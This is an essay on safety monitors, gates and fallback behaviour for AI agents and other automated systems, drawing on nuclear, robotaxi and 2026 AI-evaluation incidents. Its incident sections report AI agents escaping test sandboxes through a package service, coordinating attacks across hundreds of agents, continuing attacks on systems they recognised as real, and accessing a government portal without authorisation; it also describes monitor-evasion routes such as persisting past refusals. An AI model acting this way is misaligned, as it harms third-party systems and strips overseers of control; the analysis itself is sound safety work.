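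On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania opened and then stuck open, and coolant escaped from the reactor. An indicator light went out because the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. The water level rose in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, even though the reactor was losing water. The operators were trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted.

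The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plant owners to analyse accidents again, this time including multiple failures and mistakes by operators, and to rewrite their emergency procedures. In the new symptom-based procedures, operators can respond before they know what has happened. They check a few safety functions that have to hold in any accident. For reactors by Westinghouse, a large American manufacturer, there are six of these:

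- keeping the chain reaction shut down
- cooling the core
- carrying heat away through the steam generators
- keeping the reactor's pressure boundary intact
- keeping the containment building intact
- keeping the right amount of water in the system

For each function, a small decision tree turns instrument readings into a colour, from green (satisfied) through yellow and orange to red (under severe threat). Every colour except green points to a procedure for restoring the function.

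Six functions with up to four colours each can make up to 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, but operators don't need a procedure for each one. They deal with red before orange and orange before yellow, and take functions of the same colour in a fixed order. They therefore need at most 18 entries (six functions times three colours), and can tell which to start with in every combination.

This is possible because a nuclear accident can have a great many causes but can damage the fuel and release radiation in only a few ways. A core will overheat if it produces more heat than the plant removes, no matter what broke first. The owners also kept procedures for particular accidents, since operators can respond more precisely when they know the cause. Serious accidents are too rare to measure how much safer the change made the plants, so the case is better evidence about how many situations the procedures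 cover than about how much they improve safety.

Recognising symptoms also depends on instruments. The rising level in the pressuriser at Three Mile Island was a symptom too, but a misleading one, so plants added meters that show how close the reactor's water is to boiling. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a tsunami flooded the power supplies, and the operators lost many of the readings that symptom-based procedures rely on.

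The server's designers could write a similar rule to back up as soon as any logs are uncopied, whatever is using the disk. The more cautious shield also backs up when 3 units are free, because the agent can delete the logs next whether the backup used one unit or two. The rule works whether the disk use comes from a second program, a faulty backup tool or a cause nobody has thought of, provided no step uses more than two units.

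### Keeping the agent inside the analysed states

Designers can also leave the list as it is and restrict the agent to the states the list covers. If the agent can't leave those states, the third premise is false. Many security practitioners favour this approach. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber recommends giving each agent its own account, the minimum access it needs, and permissions that last only as long as the task. He also wants the limits built into the systems the agent connects to, so that an agent without permission to delete live data can't delete it, whatever instructions it receives. Zack Korman, who heads the AI security firm Embroidery, thinks relying entirely on a model's good behaviour is like guarding against insider threats by hiring only nice people.

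Confinement works if the boundary closes every route out, including routes through other services, and if nothing outside changes the state inside in ways the analysis ignores. A chess program in a simulator meets both conditions because the rules fix every position and every move. The server could also meet them if its disk had a fixed size and no other program could write to it. An agent limited to the three actions would then stay within the six live states, and a shield could keep it in the winning region.

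But the boundary is itself part of the state, so designers can be wrong about it, as they can about anything else in their model. For example, they may assume that the agent has no internet access. In 2026, several companies found that this assumption was wrong.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the environments did not have internet access enabled, but agents could reach an internal service for installing software packages. That service had internet access to fetch packages. Agents used it first to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet.

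OpenAI had already tried a stricter list after agents compromised the package service in June. On 5 and 6 July, it removed a shared credential, blocked the paths it knew to be vulnerable, and limited the kinds of request agents could send to the service. According to OpenAI's technical report, cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the same service, by getting into a state that OpenAI hadn't known about and the new restrictions didn't cover.

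Removing the service would have closed this route, and OpenAI did remove it after the incident, but agents can no longer get packages they need from there. OpenAI is now restricting outbound traffic to a small set of approved destinations. For high-risk work, it also rules out reaching the internet through intermediate services and uses two separate layers of network controls, so that an error in one does not necessarily let the agent out.

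A list of permitted actions for one agent would also have failed to account for interactions between agents. OpenAI meant most agents to work in isolation. Two employees of the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent a total of six days there investigating what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Analysing each agent separately is enough only if agents can't affect one another. Otherwise, the analysis has to cover their joint states. If each agent has six possible states, two agents have 36 joint states, and the number for 1,200 agents has 934 digits.

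A live monitor might have caught dangerous actions that the list missed. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the reviewer model it recommends to Codex customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. That model was not in use during the evaluation. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, after it knew what had happened.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The models' task was to find a piece of hidden information on a fictional network. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a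 misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

Here the designers and the agents shared a wrong transition model. Actions they expected to affect only simulated machines reached real ones. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and in four runs the model went on to the real company, where it got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, the model published a harmful software package that it took to be part of the exercise. The package was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

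A network filter that allowed only the exercise's own machines would have prevented all three incidents. Anthropic had set no limits on where the models could look, and it thinks a prompt explaining which systems were in scope would probably have kept them off the internet. But a list in a prompt works only if the model follows it. In all four runs that reached the real company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and continued the attack. Only the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

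Even an enforced filter would have needed testing. The designers believed the machines had no internet access, which was already equivalent to having a list of allowed addresses with no outside ones on it, but nobody had checked that the network enforced this. Anthropic says the measures that could have prevented the incidents include carefully validating every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs live.

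Trial runs would probably not have exposed the error, though a single direct check of the connection would have. Such incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs has a 96% chance of containing none.

OpenAI reports that its models also reached the public internet because of a misconfiguration in tests that Irregular ran. In other tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately provided internet access so that agents could find their own tools. Infosecurity Magazine describes an AISI evaluation in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an outside open-source project. AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic, and the team contained the incident within an hour. Even if a designer correctly records that an agent is on the internet, an immense number of different states fit that description.

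### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the hardest for a fixed list of safe actions to handle. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the agency responsible that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, and apologised.

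A stricter list of permitted websites would probably have made no difference. Any sensible list for research on medical spending would include a portal that publishes Medicare statistics, and the agent used the portal's public reporting interface, without a private account. A list of permitted requests might have helped if it had allowed only the portal's standard reports. Someone could write that list for one portal, but hardly for every site a research agent might consult.

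Designers elsewhere could not learn from the case for months. OpenAI recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing past runs, and notified the Australian agency on 10 September. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that in November the government said it would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately.

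The rule "when the expected route fails, ask a person before trying a new destination" might have covered more of these cases than any list of destinations. The agent in Australia had failed to get what it wanted from one institution before it turned to another. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target and then looked for alternatives online. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, and the 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A monitor needs no information about package services, shared company names or statistics portals to apply this rule.

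The rule would not have covered the model that published the harmful package, which did so because it saw an opportunity, not because its intended route had failed. Nobody has tested the rule on these cases. Agents following it would also ask many questions, most of them needless, because agents run into errors constantly and the user usually wants them to try another source.

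## Blocking and stopping as default responses

An agent that had to ask a person at every setback would get little done, so when it is unclear whether an action is safe, most monitors default to blocking it and letting the agent propose another. Blocking can be less cautious than it seems, because the agent's surroundings can keep changing while it does nothing, which can lead to the failure the monitor is meant to prevent.

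### The harmless-inaction assumption

Ray builds this assumption into the definitions behind the enforcement theorem. When a gate blocks an action, the run contains a "no-op" in its place, which is an action with no effect on the outside world. Ray deletes all no-ops before checking whether the run has broken a rule. A block therefore leaves the checked sequence unchanged, so it "never adds a bad prefix".

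The reasoning is sound for rules that concern only the agent's own actions, such as sending an email or copying logs before deleting them. But "free space never reaches 0" is a rule about the disk, which other programs can fill while the agent is idle. Ray acknowledges that the theorem leaves out some consequences of a block, such as delay and retries, and puts them in a separate model where the next state depends on the gate's decision.

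Suppose the database writes one unit to the disk at every step, whatever the agent does. A block then has the same effect as "continue":

| State (free space, logs) | State after a block | Can the agent still avoid failure? |
|---|---|---|
| 3, uncopied | 2, uncopied | yes, by backing up |
| 2, uncopied | 1, uncopied | no |
| 1, uncopied | failure | no |
| 3, copied | 2, copied | yes, by deleting |
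| 2, copied | 1, copied | yes, by deleting |
| 1, copied | failure | no |

At (1, uncopied), every action fails, so blocking makes nothing worse. At (2, uncopied) and (1, copied), the agent has a safe action, and blocking takes it away. The only safe action at (1, copied) is "delete logs", the kind of action a cautious risk monitor tends to block, and blocking it even once fills the disk.

The loss from blocking a harmless action therefore depends on the state. With plenty of free space, blocking a harmless deletion wastes a little time. At (1, copied), blocking a harmless deletion may be as bad as allowing a harmful one. If the two losses are equal, the monitor should block only when harm is more likely than not. A monitor with one fixed threshold will block too much at (1, copied) or too little in other states.

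Blocking an action partway through a sequence of steps can also do damage. An airline's agent that moves a customer to another flight may cancel the old booking before making the new one. If the monitor allows the cancellation and then blocks the new booking, the customer has no flight. Database engineers avoid this by grouping steps into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Steps spread over several companies' systems usually can't be grouped this way, so the monitor would have to check the whole sequence before allowing the first step, or be able to undo that step.

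### When stopping is a sound fallback

Stopping is an action too, and for a car or a database it takes several steps. It is a sound fallback if it meets three conditions:

- The agent can reach the stopped state from its present state without causing a failure on the way.
- It can hold the stopped state until a person or another system takes over.
- Neither reaching nor holding that state depends on whatever has just failed.

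Let H be the set of stopped states. The holding condition requires that, under the transition model, doing nothing in any state in H can lead only to states in H. A winning region has a similar property, but it lets the agent choose among its actions. H is usually much smaller because the agent can only do nothing.

On the server with the busy database, H is empty because the disk eventually fills in every state. The designers could add a "pause the database" action that stops all writes to the disk and makes users wait. The agent could then hold any of the six live states for as long as users can do without the database. But if the database must write unsaved data to the disk before pausing, the fallback requires the disk space that has run out.

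Many stopped states are temporary. A drone, for example, can hover only until its battery runs down. A temporary stop can be good enough if someone reliably takes over before it ends, so the designers need to know how long the agent can wait and how long help will take.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the driverless car moved to the right and braked hard, but still hit the pedestrian before stopping. It then tried to move out of traffic, pulling the person forward.

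After a collision, Cruise's software had two main responses: in many cases it pulled the car over, and in others it kept the car where it was. A collision-detection subsystem selected the response based on the road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. It wrongly classified this impact as a side collision and selected the response of pulling over.

Pulling over is often the better way to stop, since a car can stay at the kerb longer than in a traffic lane. In this case the car couldn't reach the kerb without doing harm. It had already stopped, and Cruise concluded that it should have stayed where it was. The choice of fallback also depended on the subsystem's reading of the collision, and that reading was wrong.

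Cruise changed the subsystem so that the car would remain stationary in the same situation. A rule to stay put after every collision would also have kept the car still that day, but it would leave cars stopped in fast traffic after a minor scrape.

Ordinary testing would probably not have exposed the fault. Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. NHTSA describes the defect the same way, but it quotes Cruise, so its account is not independent.

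### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked, answers were slow, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

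Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The two figures don't give a failure rate, because a car could have stopped for other reasons or in other places.

Such a backlog forms when requests arrive faster than the remote staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 5 arrive a minute, cars get their answers almost at once. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After an hour it contains 600 requests, and a car that asks then will wait half an hour. Stationary cars also hold up other cars, which may then need help themselves.

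This fits the testimony of Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, at a city hearing. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the cars had few problems early in the blackout. By evening they had come to many more dark junctions, and their requests increasingly overloaded the system.

The cars could stop easily, but many did so in the middle of junctions, where they obstructed others. They needed remote staff to get moving again, and the power cut that triggered the stops had also overloaded those staff. The fallback therefore met only one of the three conditions.

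Waymo's hotline for first responders was also slow to answer. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The city's emergency department said its dispatchers called the line 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo blamed these delays, too, on the surge in requests from cars, according to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the city's transport authority.

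In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but said its records couldn't give a complete picture. The filing is compatible with Waymo's statement to the same regulator that its stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", as reported in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

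Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More staff would help only if the company prepares for many cars needing them at the same time.

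Stopping can be unsafe for a whole fleet of robotaxis even when it would be tolerable for one car. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests in its early days, and says they worked in smaller outages. After this one, it gave its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they would cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. The change should reduce the number of stops, but it doesn't make stopping in a junction any safer, and the cars will make more of these decisions without asking for confirmation.

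Waymo also paused its service during the blackout, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Pulling over worked well in this case but was harmful in the Cruise collision, so neither "pull over" nor "stay put" works as a universal default. Crowded streets also remain a problem. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after Waymo cars added to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, the city's mayor asked California for standards for driverless cars at major events and in emergencies.

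### The Verifier Tax

A software agent can usually wait mid-task without obstructing anyone. The more common problem is what it proposes after an action is refused. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Verifier Tax*, using 165 airline and retail customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task three times with every combination of two language models and three kinds of agent, for a total of 2,970 runs.

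One kind of agent acted directly. The other two kinds planned each step and submitted each action to a checker, which could refuse it and explain why. In one version the checker looked for general errors, such as acting before identifying the customer. In the other, it also had the airline's or shop's written rules. The same language model did the planning, acting and checking.

The figures that Dantas and colleagues cite for the verifier tax, 94% of unsafe actions blocked but under 5% of tasks completed safely in most settings, come from this study. It is tempting to conclude from them that blocking ruined the agents' work. The comparison with the unchecked agents does not support this:

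| Model and domain | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, checker with rules | Completed safely, checker with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was also close to zero without a checker, so the checker didn't cause the problem, though it did little to solve it. Nor did refusals cause the low success rates that followed them, since these models failed most tasks whether or not anything blocked them. Among the agents with checkers, runs with refusals but no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, and runs with neither succeeded 21.3% of the time.

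The checked agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the unchecked ones, which is the "tax" in the paper's title. Some of the extra tokens went to the planning step, which the unchecked agents didn't have.

The 94% figure, which is for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, is also hard to interpret because the paper describes it in one place as a share of episodes and in another as a share of proposed actions. Across all agents using that model, 93.7% of retail runs contained a data-integrity violation, usually a customer or order number that the model had made up. If a checker had stopped nearly all violations, far fewer of these runs should have contained one. The checker and the later audit probably counted different things, since the checker relied on a language model's judgment, while the audit was a script that applied fixed tests to the record.

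If the checker refused three proposals in the same turn, the system accepted the last one so that the conversation could go on. In a real deployment, this rule would let an agent carry out a forbidden action by persisting. It made almost no difference in the experiment because it applied in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a checker. When Sah and colleagues rescored those runs as failures, only one run changed from a success to a failure.

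The larger weakness is that the models are small, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters. Sah and colleagues say that much larger ones might recover better. Dantas and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as moderate and consider its finding unreplicated. The study is reasonable evidence that explaining a refusal to a weak agent doesn't make it competent, but it provides little evidence about what a strong agent does after a block.

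### Simple gates that raised success

In another study, blocking raised the share of tasks completed. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four small programs on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a later version of the same benchmark. Each program checks the database before the agent changes a booking and blocks the change if it breaks a particular rule. With these programs, the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. When the experiment was repeated with three times as many runs, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

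Blocking helped because the airline's tools carried out forbidden changes. In 78% of the failures without gates, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. An agent can't recover from cancelling a non-refundable booking, but if the cancellation is blocked, it can still explain the rule to the customer. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with gates completed that task in 16 of 16 attempts, while those without completed it in at most 1 of 16. Inaction was harmless in this task because the right outcome was to leave the booking alone.

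Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, whose 161 refusals in the audit were all correct. Of the baggage gate's 42 refusals, 40 were wrong. Reddy and colleagues want engineers to audit each gate separately, because an average over the whole suite would hide a gate that mostly blocks legitimate work.

The gates did not help every agent recover. In one task, an agent kept running into a refusal, never found a permitted plan, and failed all five attempts. On retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, the gates did not improve the success rate. It fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because of a programming error in the gates, though the difference could be chance. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% on the airline tasks, but nobody has repeated that test.

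The contrast with *The Verifier Tax* is probably partly due to how the two systems decide what to block. The gates check the facts in the database, whereas the checkers relied on a language model's judgement of the conversation. But the studies also score success differently. Reddy and colleagues looked at the final database, so an agent could succeed after breaking a rule along the way, while Sah and colleagues counted any violation during the run.

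If a gate's program crashes, the system lets the action through, though most people would expect a safety check to block it. This keeps a faulty gate from stopping all work, but if the cancellation gate crashed, the airline tool would again process cancellations unchecked.

### Soteria: a plan to return to

An agent that gets only a refusal has to work out the next step alone. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a plan to return to. Before the agent uses any tool, a language model writes a plan as a graph of steps, with conditions for each branch. A program then checks that every tool call in the plan is valid, that the plan can't get stuck, and that no path through it breaks a rule. If the check fails, the model gets the reason and tries again, up to eight times.

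For example, an airline may forbid cancelling a trip once the passenger has flown part of it. If an agent's plan is to look up the booking, check its age and cancel it, without checking whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip, the program rejects the plan before the booking changes. This also prevents the agent from leaving some sequences half-finished, because the program checks the later steps before the agent takes the first.

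During the run, a monitor still checks every call, since the agent may depart from its plan. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent sees the remaining steps and can choose one. If no branch of the plan fits, the agent has to rely on its own reasoning. The system also stops the run if a tool returns a result that its description rules out, because the plan was then checked using a wrong description of the tool.

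He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks. These were the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve long procedures with files and documents. Agents with Soteria broke none of the formal rules, while the other methods kept the rules in at most 93% of tasks. On average, its success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. A success here means completing the task without breaking a rule. The table also gives the best completion rate regardless of rules:

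| Model and tasks | Best alternative, completed | Best alternative, success | Soteria, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 70.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 28.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

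Claude Opus 4.6 completed far more airline and retail tasks with Soteria than without it, even when rule-breaking runs count as complete. On Toolathlon, the rules reduced the number of tasks it completed. The airline and retail gains show that a strong model can do well under strict blocking, which *The Verifier Tax* couldn't test.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the plan's guidance after a block. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash with a verified plan but no monitor completed 62.0% of tasks, but only 38.0% of tasks without a violation. Adding the monitor eliminated the violations without changing the overall completion rate. But He and colleagues didn't test their monitor without a plan. The other systems in the comparison used different rules and different ways of checking them, so their results are an imperfect substitute for that test.

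The perfect record on rules is also partly due to scoring agents on the same formal rules that the monitor enforces. The researchers checked these rules by hand, and corrected some and added others while auditing the results. A new airline would start without that audit. Planning is expensive in conversations too, because the system writes a new plan after each customer message. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without any guardrail.

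### Why tests without blocking mislead

All three studies ran their agents with blocking switched on. Recordings of agents working without a monitor are easier to collect, but they don't show how agents respond to being blocked.

Ray proves a limit on what anyone can learn from recordings made without a monitor, using two systems that look identical until something blocks them. Suppose two agents on a server both propose to delete logs that haven't been copied. Without a monitor, both delete them and the run ends in failure. The recordings are the same, and so are the monitor's error rates on them. With a monitor, one agent stops when it is refused, while the other proposes to delete a customer's archive instead. The monitor must block once to keep the first agent's run safe and twice for the second. No calculation based on the original recordings can reveal this difference, because neither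 agent met a refusal in them.

Ray also ran 389 simulated tasks both with and without a gate. A strict gate prevented harmful outcomes in 34 tasks, but in 5 others harm occurred only with the gate. For a more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but recordings of the ungated runs could not have shown harm that occurred only with a gate. In a larger set of runs, the strict gate blocked 78% of calls and reduced the agent's success rate from 25.4% to 18.0%.

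Researchers can still use recordings to answer narrower questions. Sah and colleagues rescored 28 runs as if the third refusal had ended them, without having to predict anything, because an agent does nothing more once its run has ended. They also claim that allowing five or ten attempts would hardly change the results, which is a prediction about behaviour they did not record. The claim is plausible, since the checker gave the same reason for all three refusals in those runs, but only a new experiment could confirm it.

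### Handing over after repeated denials

Designers have to decide what happens when an agent keeps proposing actions that its monitor refuses. The checker in *The Verifier Tax* stopped blocking the agent after three refusals. Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode instead returns to manual approval, where a person decides, after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic says that before that point the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user directly, but it gives no figure for how often either happens. In one case at the company, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude proposed publishing it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

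The two limits catch different patterns. Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent is stuck on one step, while twenty in a session can accumulate even if the agent does permitted work between them. At the false-block rate of 0.4% that Anthropic reported for auto mode, an agent would make about 5,000 checked calls before reaching twenty needless blocks. In the independent stress test described earlier, the classifier refused 31.9% of the harmless actions it received. At that rate, if the errors were independent, any three consecutive harmless calls would have about a 3% chance of triggering the handover.

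Requiring human review after three blocks does not protect against a dangerous action that the classifier misses before then. Suppose an agent keeps proposing dangerous actions and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. The chance that it blocks the first three is 0.83³, or about 57%. In the other 43% of cases, at least one runs before a human has to review the agent's actions. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes the agent never changes course, but the block count can only limit how long an agent persists and does not correct the classifier's errors.

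The handover also depends on the person paying attention. People approve 97% of ordinary permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for approval. A prompt that appears only after repeated refusals, and explains them, might get similar scrutiny, but probably not if it looks like every other prompt.

The person may also not be there. Nuro, a self-driving company, runs research agents overnight in auto mode. If one of them reaches the limit at two in the morning, it may have to wait several hours, which does little harm to a research project. But if an agent that looks after a busy database has to wait, the disk might fill up before anyone wakes. If a fault in a shared service causes refusals for many agents at once, their requests will all reach people at the same time, as those from Waymo's cars did.

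## Choosing when no action is known to be safe

If nobody answers a request for help in time, the agent still has to choose. What it should do depends on why it has no action that anyone knows to be safe:

- A safe action exists, but the monitor has no record of it. On the server with 4 units free, that action is "continue".
- No safe action exists, as in the server's dead end with 1 unit free and uncopied logs.
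- The monitor can't tell whether a safe action exists. Suppose 1 unit is free and the monitor has lost its record of backups. If the logs have been copied, deleting them is safe. Otherwise every action fails.

With 4 units free, the agent should look for the safe action rather than accept any harm. In the dead end, looking for a safe action wastes time that the agent could use to limit the damage. If the record is missing, the monitor should first check whether a copy exists, as long as the disk won't fill in the meantime. If the monitor reports only "blocked", the agent can't tell which of these responses to choose.

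Some designs don't specify what an agent should do when no action is known to be safe. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) define a shield with a default policy that takes over wherever no action counts as safe, but they don't define what that policy should do. Their own shield is a table of past mistakes. When an action proves catastrophic in some state, the system adds that state and action to the table, and no agent that shares the table repeats the mistake. The table allows any action not listed for the current state, so it can't prevent a first mistake. In a dead end, agents would eventually add every action, leaving only the default policy. Shperberg and colleagues also assume that the agent learns which action was the real mistake, which in a dead end is the earlier step that led into it.

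### A server with only bad options

Suppose the server has 1 unit of free disk space and holds logs that haven't been copied, and the database will fill the disk at the next step unless stopped. A full disk corrupts the database, which carries a penalty of 100. The penalty is 10 for losing the logs and 1 for pausing customers' orders. The designers have added a "pause writes" command that works 95% of the time; if it fails, the disk fills. The agent can also ask a person to attach a larger disk, but the person replies soon enough only half the time.

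| Choice | Possible results | Expected cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause writes | orders paused (95%), corruption (5%) | 5.95 | 100 |
| Delete logs | logs lost | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for a reply | larger disk (50%), corruption (50%) | 50 | 100 |
| Continue or back up | corruption | 100 | 100 |

The expected harm of an action is the sum of its possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. For pausing, that is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95. An agent that minimises expected harm therefore pauses, while one that minimises the worst possible harm deletes the logs.

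### Expected harm or the worst case

The ACAS X table uses expected costs, so it can still rank the advisories when none of them is safe. But this approach needs numerical estimates, and small errors in them can reverse the choice. On the server, the two actions have the same expected cost if pausing fails about 9% of the time. An engineer who saw 5 failures in 100 tests would estimate a failure rate of 5%, but at 95% confidence could rule out only rates above about 10%, so the tests don't settle whether pausing is better. They were probably also done on a server with plenty of free space, where the command may be more reliable.

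An agent that can list what could happen, but does not know how likely each outcome is, can still choose the action whose worst case is least bad. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to plan emergency landings for drones. Its planner scores each route by the greatest danger that any hazard poses at any point along it, then looks for the route with the lowest score.

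This rule gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. If deleting the logs had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the database, its worst case would also be 100, and the rule would give the agent no reason to prefer deleting them to letting the disk fill. Designers can avoid this by ignoring sufficiently unlikely results, but then they need probabilities again.

Expected harm is the better guide when engineers have measured the probabilities in similar conditions. If the probabilities are guesses, there is a good case for deleting the logs, because that limits the loss to 10 even if the guesses are badly wrong.

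### Breaking the least important rule

Designers who can't put a number on each harm may still be able to rank the harms. In minimum-violation planning, which Jana Tumova and colleagues developed for self-driving cars in 2013, a planner that can't obey every rule searches for a plan that breaks the least important ones as little as possible. A car may cross a solid line to get past a vehicle blocking its lane, but not if that would endanger someone. In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed the rulebook, in which some rules outrank others and some pairs have no ranking. One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-ranking rule. Waymo's fix for school buses likewise ranked two rules, giving staying stopped precedence over not being in the way.

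On the server, protecting the database from corruption would rank first, keeping the logs second and taking orders third. If the planner assumes that every command works, it pauses writes, because that breaks only the rule about orders. If it takes failures into account, it compares the risk of corruption first. That risk is 5% for pausing writes and zero for deleting the logs, so it deletes the logs.

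A strict ranking would still favour deletion if the pause command failed only once in a million attempts, because no loss of logs can outweigh any risk of corruption. Few owners would agree. A ranking is easier to write than a table of numerical penalties, but it can't represent how much of one harm is worth accepting to reduce the risk of another.

### Keeping the best remaining margin

The safety value function, which gives the largest margin from failure that an agent can keep, also ranks actions in a dead end. Pandya and colleagues define a fallback policy that takes the action with the highest value, so it still picks an action when every value is negative. But the ranking is useful only if the margin measures how bad a failure is. In the earlier server example, every failure had a margin of −1, so all the actions would tie.

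Suppose the designers use the harm values above as margins, with −100 for corruption, −10 for lost logs and −1 for paused orders. If they average over the possible outcomes, pausing has a value of −5.95 and deleting −10, so the agent pauses. If they use the worst outcome, pausing has a value of −100, so the agent deletes. The margin rule therefore matches the expected-harm rule in the first case and the worst-case rule in the second, so it doesn't help the designers choose between them.

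It can also miss repeated harm. Because the value depends on the lowest margin at any point in a run, a plan that loses the logs once has the same value as one that loses a new batch every day.

### Steps that can be undone or that yield information

An agent that is unsure of its predictions can prefer actions that someone could reverse. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classifies financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. It recommends stronger monitoring where actions are irreversible or the stakes are high. The monitor would either halt the agent or escalate to a person.

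A preference for reversible actions favours pausing the server, since someone can resume the writes later. But a ban on irreversible actions would go too far. If the agent couldn't pause the server, the ban would stop it from deleting the logs, and it would wait while the disk filled, even though nobody can undo corruption either.

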